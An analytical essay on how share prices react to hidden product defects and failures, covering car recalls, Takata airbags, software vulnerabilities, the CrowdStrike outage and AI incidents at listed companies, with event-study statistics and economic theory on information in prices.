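General Motors shares did not react clearly when the company first announced its ignition-switch recall in February 2014. They fell 5% on March 11, after news of investigations by Congress and federal prosecutors. The market fell 0.5% that day, so GM fell about 4.5 percentage points more than the market, roughly three times the normal daily variation. Investors seem to have cared more about what GM had concealed than about the cost of replacing a cheap part.

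The size of the loss depends on the period measured. The fall on March 11 cost shareholders about $3 billion, close to the $2.6 billion that GM eventually paid in penalties and settlements. By April the shares had fallen below $33, according to a newspaper headline quoted by Gao, Xie and colleagues. That was a loss of at least $6.5 billion since March 10, close to the roughly $6.7 billion that GM spent on penalties, settlements and $4.1 billion of repairs for all its 2014 recalls. A researcher could therefore make the market look accurate with either period. But the longer one is weak evidence, because the shares fell about 8% relative to the market and ordinary noise over those weeks was about 7%.

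### Takata and the missing event date

The Japanese company Takata made airbags for many of the world's carmakers. It inflated them with ammonium nitrate, which can break down after years of heat and moisture and then explode with too much force, throwing metal fragments at the driver. When Takata settled with US prosecutors in 2017, it admitted that it had given carmakers false test data since about 2000.

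Honda's first recall in 2008 covered only about 4,000 cars. The recalls grew in stages over the next decade, as inflators aged and carmakers found that more models were at risk. They eventually covered about 67 million inflators in the United States alone.

| Date | News | Takata's shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | Honda recalls about 4,000 cars | No figure |
| April 11, 2013 | Japanese carmakers recall about 3.4 million vehicles | About −9% |
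| October 21, 2014 | NHTSA has urged owners to get their airbags replaced immediately | About −23% |
| November 5, 2015 | Honda has decided to stop using Takata's inflators | About −25% |
| June 2017 | Takata files for bankruptcy | Nearly worthless |

Takata's airbag recalls offer no obvious date for an event study, because the first recall was too small to reveal the problem and by 2015 investors had known about it for years. Takata's share price also can't measure the total cost, because the company was worth only around $2 billion before the crisis and went bankrupt with liabilities of more than $9 billion. Carmakers had to pay for many of the repairs, so their shareholders bore part of the loss.

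A slow series of recalls can make a large loss hard to detect. Suppose a defect will cost a company 40% of its value, and its shares have daily noise of 2.5%. If investors learn everything in one day, the test statistic is −16. If the news comes in ten equal steps, each announcement lowers the price by about 4% and has a statistic of −1.6, which is not significant. Adding up all ten days gives a significant statistic of about −5, but only if the researcher knows every date.

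Investors may also work out after the third recall that many more will follow. The remaining 28% loss may then come on days without any announcement, in which case the other seven recalls would have no effect on the price. A study of all ten would find an average loss of 1.2% per recall, or 12% in total, less than a third of the true loss.

The clean-window rule makes this problem worse because it drops recalls that come soon after one another. This removes double counting but can exclude the companies with the most serious defects. *Can Recalls be Painless?* (Pupovac, 2019) examines whether investors react differently when a carmaker splits a recall into several announcements instead of making a single one.

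A University of Notre Dame study of 3,117 recalls between 1966 and 2013 found that carmakers delay recalls and announce them close to other recalls. This clustering makes it harder to separate the fall in one company's stock price from the effect of news about the rest of the industry. NHTSA does not require carmakers to report when they first learned of a defect, whereas the FDA's records of drug and device recalls include that date. Researchers usually have to wait for a lawsuit or an official investigation to find out how long a carmaker knew about a defect.

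## Flaws and outages in ordinary software

Software makers disclose safety flaws far more often than carmakers announce recalls. The main public catalogue of security flaws gained about 40,000 entries in 2024, most of them vulnerabilities, which are errors an attacker could use to break into or disable a computer. A researcher who finds one usually tells the maker privately and waits, often for 90 days, while the maker writes a fix, called a patch. The public therefore often learns about the flaw and the patch on the same day, before the flaw has hurt anyone.

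Shareholders in software companies also have less to lose than shareholders in carmakers. A patch costs little to send out, and software contracts usually limit the maker's liability to roughly what the customer paid. The loss L in the formula for warnings should be small, because customers bear most of the harm.

### What a vulnerability costs the software maker

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007), Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal studied 147 vulnerability announcements about 18 software makers between 1999 and 2004. They collected them from newspapers and from industry sources such as CERT, which publishes security alerts. After an announcement, the maker's shares lost an average of about 0.6%, or $0.86 billion in value. Losses were larger when the flaw was severe, when the maker was small or faced strong competition,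 and when the maker had no patch ready.

The effect of the patch makes sense, since attackers can exploit a flaw freely until a patch exists. But a missing patch may also mean that the maker ignored a private warning, or that someone published the flaw without warning the maker first. Investors could be reacting to any of these.

A loss of $0.86 billion is far more than it costs to write a patch. Not every flaw can cause a loss that large, because a company with 50 such announcements would lose a quarter of its value. Newspapers pick out the most alarming flaws, so the losses in the sample are probably larger than the typical loss.

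The average is also less certain than it looks. If software shares' daily returns had a standard deviation of 2.5% in those years, an average over 147 announcements would have a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points and a test statistic of about −2.9. This assumes the shares were no more volatile than usual when the news came out.

### What better statistics do to the losses from cyber incidents

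Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a later version of the 2024 study by Celeny and colleagues. The paper covers companies that suffered cyber incidents, not the makers of the faulty software, and excludes companies that sell cybersecurity. They filtered 106,248 news headlines down to 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022, and measured returns over three days centred on each incident.

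The average loss was 0.89% after subtracting only each share's own average return, and 0.74% with a three-factor model, which also allows for movements in the market, in small companies relative to large ones, and in cheap shares relative to expensive ones. The estimated total loss was $277 billion. The median loss was only $123 million, against a mean of about $1.7 billion, so a few very large companies must account for most of the total. A company worth $1 trillion, with random daily movements of 1.5% in its share price, typically gains or loses $26 billion over three days by chance.

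Maréchal and colleagues describe the uncorrected losses as significant well below the 1% level, but their own test statistics run from −1.86 to −2.58, which corresponds to levels between about 6% and 1%. They then applied two corrections to the 126 incidents for which they had complete data:

| Test statistic | Own average return as benchmark | Three-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −2.26 | −2.58 |
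| Corrected for correlation between companies | −0.70 | −2.10 |
| Corrected for correlation and added volatility | −0.32 | −1.23 |

The fully corrected statistic is

A·√n / (s·√(1 + (n − 1)·r))

Here A is the average abnormal return after dividing each return by that share's usual variability, and n is the number of observations. The term s measures how widely the reactions varied, and would be about 1 if returns varied as much around an incident as at other times. The last two rows of the table imply that s was about 1.7 under the three-factor model, so reactions varied about 70% more than the ordinary test assumes.

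The average correlation between companies' abnormal returns, r, was only 0.012, but with 126 incidents even that raises the uncertainty by about 58%. Correcting for this correlation seems too strict here, because the correction suits companies that share an event date, such as nuclear utilities after a meltdown. These incidents took place over nine years, and one company's noise in 2015 is almost unrelated to another's in 2020. Without the correction, the three-factor statistic would be about −1.9, just short of the usual threshold. The average loss is therefore uncertain, but the study does not show that it is zero.

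The findings about particular kinds of incident are weaker than they appear. Data breaches cost companies an average of 1.3%, significant at the 10% level in the larger sample and the 5% level in the smaller one. But Maréchal and colleagues tested 11 types of incident and do not seem to have applied the same corrections to these tests. If none of the types had any effect, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one result would be significant at the 10% level. The estimated loss of 5.2% for healthcare companies was not significant in the main regression.

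Measured losses are larger when stock prices are tracked for longer. *Discerning Cyber Risk*, a report by the investor advisory firm ISS, found that American companies underperformed the market by nearly 5% on average after significant cyber incidents between 2022 and 2024. The incidents may not explain all of this underperformance, because companies that get hacked may be weaker in other ways and errors in the benchmark build up over time.

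The correction for volatility also matters for older studies of rare failures, so the table shows some earlier test statistics divided by 1.7. This is only a rough guide, because the right factor will differ between events.

| Finding | Test statistic | Divided by 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Merck after the Vioxx withdrawal | −7.7 | −4.5 |
| Morton Thiokol on the day of the Challenger disaster | −6.5 | −3.8 |
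| Carmakers after recalls, 1975–81 | About −4.2 | −2.5 |
| Software makers after vulnerability announcements | About −2.9 | −1.7 |
| US utilities after Chernobyl, already corrected for correlation | About −1.5 | −0.9 |

The large falls at single companies easily pass this test. The small average losses, including the one Telang and Wattal found, are more doubtful. The results for early car recalls also pass, but their overlapping event windows are still a problem.

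### Meltdown and Spectre

Two flaws in computer processors, Meltdown and Spectre, stayed secret for seven months while the industry prepared patches. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in its fast memory. An attacker's program could measure those traces to work out passwords or other secrets. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's processors, while Spectre also affected those of its rival AMD and others. The flaws were in hardware, but software changes could block most attacks, although they slowed some computers down.

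Google's security researchers told Intel and AMD about flaws in processors in June 2017, and the companies agreed to disclose them on January 9, 2018. But Linux programmers had to prepare their fixes in public. On December 26, an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's processors did not need one of these fixes. A specialist could have inferred that Intel had a serious problem, but Intel's share price hardly moved over the following week.

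The technology site The Register reported the flaw on January 2. Intel's shares closed 1.5% higher that day and fell only once the story had spread:

| Date | Intel | AMD | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2018 | −3.4% | +5.2% | +0.6% |
| January 4, 2018 | −1.8% | +4.9% | +0.4% |

Intel lost about $11 billion in market value over the two days, and its stock fell roughly 6% relative to the market. With daily noise of 1.2%, the test statistic is about −3.7. AMD's stock rose, which suggests investors expected it to win customers from Intel, although Spectre affected AMD's processors too.

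Intel reported strong results on January 25, and the next day its shares closed at $50.08, above the $46.85 they had reached before the fall. The recovery fits the view that a flaw with a patch costs the maker little, even when it affects most of the world's computers. It does not prove that investors had overreacted, because the results contained other good news.

Intel chief executive Brian Krzanich's share sale attracted more suspicion than the stock price did. On November 29, 2017, more than five months after Google's warning, he sold about 890,000 Intel shares for $39 million. He kept 250,000, the minimum the company required him to own. He sold under a trading plan, which lets executives schedule sales in advance, but he had adopted it only in October. Intel said the sale had nothing to do with the flaws.

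If Krzanich did sell because of the flaws, he gained nothing by it. He received about $44 a share, slightly less than the price after the two-day fall, and would have made more than $5 million extra by waiting until late January. He could not have known in November how the market would react, so the outcome is not evidence of what he intended. But even someone who knows everything about a defect may be unable to profit from it if the company's ordinary business moves the price more than the defect does.

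### The CrowdStrike update

The American company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that detects attacks on its customers' computers. On July 19, 2024, without warning to investors, a faulty update to Falcon crashed more than 8 million Windows machines and disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced that February. A new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. This did no harm for months, because every rule, including those used in testing, accepted any value in the last field. The July update contained the first rule that checked that field. Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist, and because it runs in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages,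 though doing so could have limited the damage.

Nobody seems to have known about the mismatch beforehand, so not even the strong form of market efficiency implies that the price should have reflected it. Investors did have a hint of the danger in June 2024, when Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, warned users that Falcon could crash some of their machines. CrowdStrike's shares rose more than 20% that month, helped by good results and the company's entry into the S&P 500. Like the valve failure at Davis-Besse, the warning would have looked routine to anyone who read it.

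According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC, more than nine hours before trading opened in New York. CrowdStrike had accepted responsibility before the market opened, so investors did not have to guess who was to blame. Microsoft's shares fell 0.7%, the same as the market, although the crashed machines ran Windows. Shares in SentinelOne, a CrowdStrike competitor, rose about 8%.

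| Date | CrowdStrike's share price | Change from July 18 |
|---|---|---|
| July 18, 2024 | $343 | – |
| July 19, 2024 | $305 | −11% |
| July 22, 2024 | $264 | −23% |
| July 30, 2024 | $234 | −32% |
| Early August 2024 | About $218 | −36% |
| November 2024 | Above $343 | Recovered |

By July 30 the company had lost $25 billion in market value, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Only about a third of that loss came on the first day, whereas almost all of the fall in Merck's shares came at the first trade. Investors knew at once that the defect was real, but they learned its cost gradually. Analysts downgraded the shares on July 22, and Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days after other airlines had recovered. The shares fell nearly 10% on July 30, after a report that Delta had hired a prominent lawyer to seek compensation. Each of the large falls came with fresh news, so the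 slow decline is weak evidence that the market was slow to react.

The total fall in CrowdStrike's market value still looks too large in hindsight. The company reported about $95 million in outage-related costs in the nine months to April 2025. Delta says it lost about $500 million, but even if CrowdStrike had to pay all of that, it would be only 2% of the fall. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Shareholders therefore lost several times as much as those customers did, although a fall in share price usually understates the harm a defect does to others.

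Investors must have feared mainly that customers would leave. They had valued CrowdStrike at about $83 billion, more than 25 times its annual revenue, so even a modest cut in expected growth would have cost them a lot of money. But CrowdStrike kept about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers in the months after the outage. By November the shares were above their pre-outage price, though they still trailed the S&P 500, which had risen about 8%.

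The later gains have little to do with the outage. InTickers' *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. (CRWD) Stock Analysis* gives a price of $216.68 in late August 2026. CrowdStrike had split each share into four that July (CrowdStrike, 2026), so this equals about $867 per pre-split share, two and a half times the price before the outage. The company had reported a first-quarter record for new subscription revenue.

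The courts have mostly sided with CrowdStrike. Shareholders sued on July 30, 2024, alleging that the company had concealed poor testing. They cited former employees who said the company had "no test plans and no quality assurance team". In January 2026 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the suit. He found two statements about government security requirements questionable, but found that the shareholders had not adequately alleged that executives had a motive to mislead investors or were severely reckless, according to Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026). He allowed the shareholders to file an amended complaint. In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal of a separate suit by airline passengers.

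Delta's suit is the main test of whether a contract can protect a software maker from the cost of a failure. CrowdStrike's lawyers said in 2024 that its contract with the airline capped any liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue most of its case, including a claim of gross negligence, which might allow damages above the cap. The Justice Department closed its inquiry into CrowdStrike on September 25, 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *CrowdStrike (CRWD) is Clearing Hurdles. Can its Financial Momentum Do the Rest?*, but the SEC's questions remained unresolved.

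## AI failures at listed companies

The fault in CrowdStrike's update was a mismatch that programmers could find and correct. Many AI systems learn their behaviour from data, so they can give a wrong or dangerous answer even when the program runs as written. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such failures, gives as examples an autonomous car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that causes a market crash, and a facial recognition system that causes the arrest of an innocent person.

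Most recorded AI failures can't show up in a share price. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,001 incidents from three public databases, dating from January 2016 to September 2026. In 6,771 of them, no company that files reports with the SEC had provided or used the system. OpenAI, the privately owned maker of ChatGPT, appeared in more incidents than any company with SEC filings except Google's parent, Alphabet.

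### What the larger samples show

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) carried out an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that the failures lowered the companies' value. Small companies lost a larger percentage of their value than big ones, and recent failures caused larger losses than older ones. Accuracy failures caused the largest losses, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

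That order makes sense if share prices reflect only what shareholders lose. An inaccurate system often hurts the company that uses it, whereas an unfair one mostly hurts other people. In November 2021 the property company Zillow closed its home-buying business because it could not predict house prices accurately enough, which had left it with thousands of overpriced houses. Its shares fell 25% in a day, although nobody had been injured.

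The ranking is less certain. If each of the four types had 30 failures and the shares had daily noise of 2%, the average three-day losses of two types would have to differ by about 1.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. Few of the average losses in the larger studies of recalls or cyber incidents were even that big.

Ordinary news about AI also moves share prices slightly. Keil, Martin and Schiereck, in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, studied 526 AI-related announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. The average return over three days was −0.176%. A small average loss after AI failures might therefore partly reflect investors' doubts about spending on AI.

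Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tianqi Jiang, Jordan Neyland and two co-authors, which reported that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had disclosed the risk. The formula for warnings predicts this for any risk already in the price. But company size could produce the same pattern, because a single incident seldom matters much to a very large company, whether or not it disclosed the risk. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, account for 87% of the incidents whose type of risk appeared in company filings.

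Clean event windows are hard to find because the incidents are concentrated at a few companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with filings. These five companies averaged roughly one incident each every nine trading days. If the incidents came at random, about two-thirds of 11-day windows would contain another incident at the same company. Dropping the overlapping windows, as Hoffer and colleagues did for car recalls, would remove most of the sample.

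The recorded dates are another difficulty, because investors may have learned of a failure on a different day. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents, the records did not include when the harm began, so the researchers used the date a database gave for the incident. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

### A 21% loss at five financial companies

The largest estimated loss comes from a sample of only five US companies. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average short-term cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −21.04%. That is close to Merck's abnormal loss after it withdrew Vioxx, and more than 20 times the average loss that Maréchal and colleagues found after cyber incidents.

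One company's collapse can dominate the average of a five-company sample. In August 2012 faulty trading software cost the brokerage Knight Capital about $440 million in under an hour, and its shares fell about 75% in two days. If one company in a sample of five fell that far, the other four would have to lose only 7.6% each to bring the average to −21%. The test statistic would then be about −1.6, short of the roughly −2.8 required for statistical significance with five companies. It is debatable whether Knight belongs in a sample of AI failures, because its software followed fixed rules and many people would not call it AI.

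Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, model AI failures as rare, sudden losses with no matching gains. If they are right, the average loss across a handful of cases will usually be misleading, because it will be too low if the sample contains no disaster and much too high if it contains one.

Other problems at the five companies could also account for part of the loss. Durongkadej and colleagues found that companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flow than companies without them. As with cyber incidents, the financial weakness may have preceded the AI incidents, and shares in weak companies fall further on any bad news. Attributing the 21% loss to AI would require ruling out the effects of earnings reports, funding problems and market turmoil around each date.

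The study also reports that the loss spread to the rest of the financial industry, whose shares fell 0.13% over three days. If financial shares as a group have daily noise of 0.7% relative to the market, an average over five three-day windows has an uncertainty of about 0.5 percentage points, about four times the estimated fall.

*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) reports that a search of regulators' websites for AI-related incidents since 2010 found 20 algorithmic trading errors, none of which appeared in four well-known AI incident databases. A researcher who relied on those databases would therefore miss these errors, which can ruin a financial company in a day.

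Better evidence on banks comes from operational losses rather than share prices. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) used confidential supervisory data on large US banking groups. Groups that invested more in AI had higher operational losses per dollar of assets, mainly from fraud by outsiders, disputes with clients and system failures. Some of the losses were severe, which gives shareholders reason to worry. But the finding concerns banks' overall investment in AI, and doesn't show that AI systems caused particular losses.

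### Dated prices for individual cases

The table gives daily price changes for three companies whose AI systems failed, and for Microsoft, together with some of their other news.

| Date | News | Share price | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7, 2023 | Microsoft presents its AI search engine | Alphabet +4.6% | +1.3% |
| February 8, 2023 | The press reports an error by Google's chatbot, Bard | Alphabet −7.7% | −1.1% |
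| February 9, 2023 | The day after | Alphabet −4.4% | −0.9% |
| February 14, 2023 | The press reports errors in Microsoft's presentation | Microsoft +0.3% | 0.0% |
| October 24, 2023 | California suspends GM's Cruise robotaxis | GM −2.3% | +0.7% |
| November 29, 2023 | GM announces a share buyback and lower spending on Cruise | GM +9.4% | −0.1% |
| June 22, 2016 | Tesla has offered to buy the solar company SolarCity | Tesla −10.5% | −0.2% |
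| July 1, 2016 | Tesla has disclosed a death in a car using Autopilot | Tesla +2.0% | +0.2% |
| December 13, 2023 | Tesla recalls 2 million cars over Autopilot | Tesla +1.0% | +1.4% |
| August 1, 2025 | A jury orders Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash | Tesla −1.8% | −1.6% |

### Google's Bard demonstration

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In an advertisement, Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on February 8, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

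The mistake itself could hardly have cost Alphabet anything, because Bard was not yet open to the public and nobody had relied on the answer. The defect was also not hidden. Investors already knew that chatbots invent facts, and CNBC had reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had discussed the problem with staff.

Fear that Google would lose the search market could explain Alphabet's fall of 6.6% relative to the stock market. Search advertising brought in 57% of Alphabet's revenue in 2022. If the search business made up half of the company's value, a rise of 13 percentage points in the chance of losing that business would justify the fall. Bard's error may have suggested that Google was rushing to catch up. Google's presentation about AI and search in Paris that day also disappointed investors who had hoped for more details of Bard.

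Microsoft's own presentation on February 7 contained similar mistakes. Its search engine, Bing, gave wrong figures when it summarised the financial results of the clothing company Gap. Microsoft's shares rose slightly when the press reported this a week later. Bing had less than a tenth of the search market, so Microsoft had far more to gain than to lose. The same kind of failure had very different effects on the two companies' share prices, which suggests that investors were reacting to competition rather than to the risk of wrong answers.

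Microsoft gained little at Alphabet's expense on the day of the Bard report. Microsoft's shares fell 0.3%, slightly less than the market. They had risen 4% the day before, when Alphabet's shares also rose.

The result depends heavily on which days are included. With daily noise of 1.5%, Alphabet's fall on February 8 has a test statistic of about −4.4. But part of that fall reversed an unusual rise the day before, and over the two days together the shares fell about 3% relative to the market, with a statistic of only about −1.6. Adding February 9 makes the loss about 7% and the result significant again, although the press reported no new error that day. In mid-May, after Google had presented more AI products, the shares stood above $115, compared with $107.64 before the report about Bard.

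### General Motors and Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, GM's robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next day, according to a report Cruise commissioned from a law firm. Cruise later admitted sending NHTSA a false report that omitted the dragging. On October 24 California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, accusing the company of misrepresenting their safety. By then, people inside the company had known for three weeks about something that would have alarmed investors. They may have known about other flaws for longer. The Intercept reported in November that internal safety documents described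 the cars' difficulty in recognising children.

GM's shares fell 3% relative to the market on the day of the suspension, a loss of about $1.2 billion. The fall is not statistically significant, given daily noise of 2%, and other news could have caused some or all of it. That morning GM reported its quarterly results and withdrew its profit forecast because of a strike, and the union extended the strike to one of GM's most profitable factories.

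The fall was also smaller than it should have been if investors had valued Cruise highly. GM was worth about $40 billion. If investors had valued its stake in Cruise at $10 billion and the suspension had destroyed half of that, GM's shares should have fallen by more than 12%. Investors either expected Cruise to return to the road quickly or had never thought it was worth much.

Later events support the second explanation. Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. On November 29 GM said it would spend much less on Cruise, and GM's shares rose 9.4%. GM also announced a $10 billion share buyback, about a quarter of the company, so the rise alone is weak evidence of how investors viewed Cruise. But GM's shares also rose in late trading when it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

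Cruise had cost GM more than $10 billion since 2016 and was losing over $700 million a quarter. The fines and the reported settlement with the pedestrian came to less than $20 million. If shareholders expected Cruise's losses to continue, an accident that led GM to close the business could have raised the value of their shares. L, the loss in the formula for warnings, would then be close to zero or negative, however dangerous the cars were.

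The effect of a similar accident at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, would be even harder to detect in Alphabet's share price. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026, when Alphabet was worth about $4 trillion. A safety failure that destroyed a quarter of Waymo's value would lower Alphabet's share price by less than 0.8%, about half the ordinary noise in its daily returns.

### Tesla's Autopilot

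Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes the car, but the driver must watch the road. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. According to Tesla, neither he nor Autopilot noticed the white trailer against the bright sky.

Tesla told NHTSA about the fatal crash on May 16. Two days later it announced a share sale, and sold new shares at $215 each without mentioning the death. The public learned of the crash only on June 30, when NHTSA opened an investigation. Fortune magazine then questioned whether Tesla should have told the buyers. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that the crash was not material to the company's value.

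Tesla's shares fell in late trading on June 30, 2016, after the disclosure of the first known death in a car using Autopilot. They rose 2% the next day to $216.50, slightly more than buyers had paid in the company's May share offering. A week before the disclosure, the shares had fallen 10.5% after Tesla offered to buy SolarCity. Investors seem to have cared much more about an expensive acquisition than about the death.

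Of the three companies, Tesla had the closest thing to a hidden defect in the product itself. The death was not made public for almost eight weeks, and specialists knew the technology's limits. Mobileye, which supplied Autopilot's camera system, said after the disclosure that its technology was not yet designed to detect vehicles crossing the car's path. However, it is arguable whether this was a defect. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without ordering a recall, so investors who ignored the crash had judged the immediate cost correctly.

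NHTSA has linked Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had misused the system. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2 million cars to give drivers stronger warnings, which it did through a software update that cost very little. Tesla's shares fell 0.4% relative to the market.

In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla partly responsible for a death in 2019 and ordered it to pay $243 million. Tesla was worth about $1 trillion, so the award came to 0.02% of its value, and a price drop of that size would have been too small to detect. The shares moved almost exactly with the market, which fell that day after weak employment figures. The verdict could have mattered more as a sign of what other juries might decide, but even 40 such awards would have come to about 1% of Tesla's value, well within the share price's normal daily variation of 3%.

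Investors had reason to expect crashes involving Tesla's cars. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, a much higher share than at Alphabet or Meta. But Tesla's share price can't show how much investors had deducted for that risk, because the company's value depended heavily on hopes that its cars would one day drive themselves. News about Autopilot could therefore change expected sales and expected liability at the same time.

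### AI news in 2026

In 2026 some of the clearest stock price reactions followed evidence that AI worked. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined share prices around news about AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. On February 24 prices fell most at companies whose revenue the agents most directly threatened. Trading volume roughly doubled at those that sold services, but it also doubled in the comparison group, so heavy trading alone did not show that investors expected losses.

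Share price reactions to AI failures can be hard to interpret. If an AI company's product fails badly, shares in the businesses it threatens may rise, while shares in other AI companies may fall because investors expect regulation. Interpreting price reactions also matters in court, as in the Boeing suits. Johannesson and colleagues report that AI accounted for more than 40% of the shareholder class actions that Stanford Law School's database linked to current trends in 2025.

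The market index may now distort event studies in the same way as an industry index. ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (September 2026) reported that some analysts saw renewed scrutiny of AI as a risk to the whole stock market. Suppose companies that depend on AI make up 40% of an index, and a serious failure lowers their shares by 5%. The index then falls 2%. For an AI company with a beta of 1, an event study would subtract the index's fall and report a loss of 3% instead of 5%.

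## How knowledge of a defect reaches traders, and what stops it

Three weeks before investors found out, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian. Such knowledge can affect a share price only if someone trades on it or tells people who trade. Economists have fairly detailed theories of when this happens, but they have tested them mostly on accounting fraud, so applying the results to safety defects is an inference.

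### How much knowledge a price can contain

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among many people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, and that no central planner could collect it. Prices convey part of this knowledge. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. A share price could convey knowledge of a defect in the same way. One trader hears that a part failed a test, and another hears that a customer wants a second supplier. Each sells some shares, and investors who know neither fact see the price fall.

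Finding a hidden defect costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), pointed out that if prices reflected all information, a trader who had paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price. Nobody would then pay for research, so prices would contain no information from it.

Their model splits a share's return into two parts:

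u = θ + ε

Any trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who have paid sell when θ is low, which pushes the price down. The others try to infer θ from the price, but the supply of shares also varies at random, so they cannot tell whether a fall reflects bad news or just an owner who needed cash. Traders keep paying for research until the advantage it gives is worth no more than it costs. The results imply that the price then fails to reveal this share of the variation in θ:

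hidden share = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here *a* measures traders' aversion to risk, and *n* is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If the formula gives 1 or more, nobody pays for research and traders can learn nothing about θ from the price.

For a hidden defect, n is usually tiny. Take the hypothetical company in the first section, which has a 2% chance of a defect that would cost a tenth of its value. Research that established whether the defect existed would explain only about 0.3% of the variation in the share's return over a year, because ordinary noise in that return is about 24%. A trader with $100 million and a typical aversion to risk would pay at most about $85,000 for the answer, far less than it costs to run a large drug trial or test a rocket joint. The calculation is rough, because the model assumes that returns follow a bell curve, while a defect causes a rare, large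 loss. But it suggests that investors will mostly learn about defects from people who come across them while doing other work.

A trader who knows about a defect may still not trade on it. *Arbitrage Chains* (Dow and Gorton, 1993) models traders who know about a distant event but have to close their positions before it happens. They profit only if other informed traders move the price while they hold those positions. Suppose trading costs 1% and another informed seller would lower the price by 4%. Selling is then worthwhile only if the chance of such a seller appearing is above 25%. That second seller would need a third seller for the same reason, so it is possible that none of them will sell. In the model, informed traders therefore wait until the event is fairly close, but traders who know about a hidden defect usually have no idea when it will come to light.

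### Engineers who know and may not trade

The people who know most about a defect usually work for the company or its suppliers. US law generally forbids them to trade the company's shares on important nonpublic information, or to pass the information to someone who will. In the Challenger, 737 MAX and Vioxx cases, such people held much of the most alarming evidence. They could legally have gone to a regulator or a journalist, but a successful trade could have paid them more.

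Outsiders who discover a flaw through their own research are generally free to trade on it. But they may not have much money, and investors who do have money may not be able to judge the research.

### Why short sellers can be right and still lose

Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, studied the consequences of this division between specialists and the people who finance them. The specialists trade with other people's money, and those people cannot tell whether a loss means that the specialist is incompetent or that a good bet has not yet paid off. They therefore withdraw money after losses. In the model, the money a specialist still has to invest is

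F₂ = F₁ × (a·x + 1 − a)

F₁ is the starting amount, x is the final value of each dollar invested, and a (here unrelated to risk aversion) measures how strongly clients respond to results. If a is 2, a loss of 10% shrinks the fund by 20%. The specialist may have to give up the position when the price is furthest from its correct value. Fear of this may also lead the specialist to start with a smaller position.

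Suppose a fund correctly foresaw a second crash and sold Boeing shares short at about $350 on November 13, 2018, when the press reported that pilots had not known about MCAS. By the end of February it would have lost about 26% on the position. If that was its only investment and a was 2, losses and withdrawals would have taken about half its money. The crash came in March, but even after the two-day fall that followed, the shares closed at $375.41, and the fund would still have been down 7% on the position.

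Shleifer and Vishny note that ordinary volatility in one company's shares matters a great deal to specialists, who make only a few large bets and cannot spread the risk. In their example, many funds bought bank shares as prices fell in 1990 and 1991, lost most of their clients' money when prices fell further, and closed before the recovery. The same reasoning implies that some overpriced, volatile shares will stay overpriced because selling them short is too risky.

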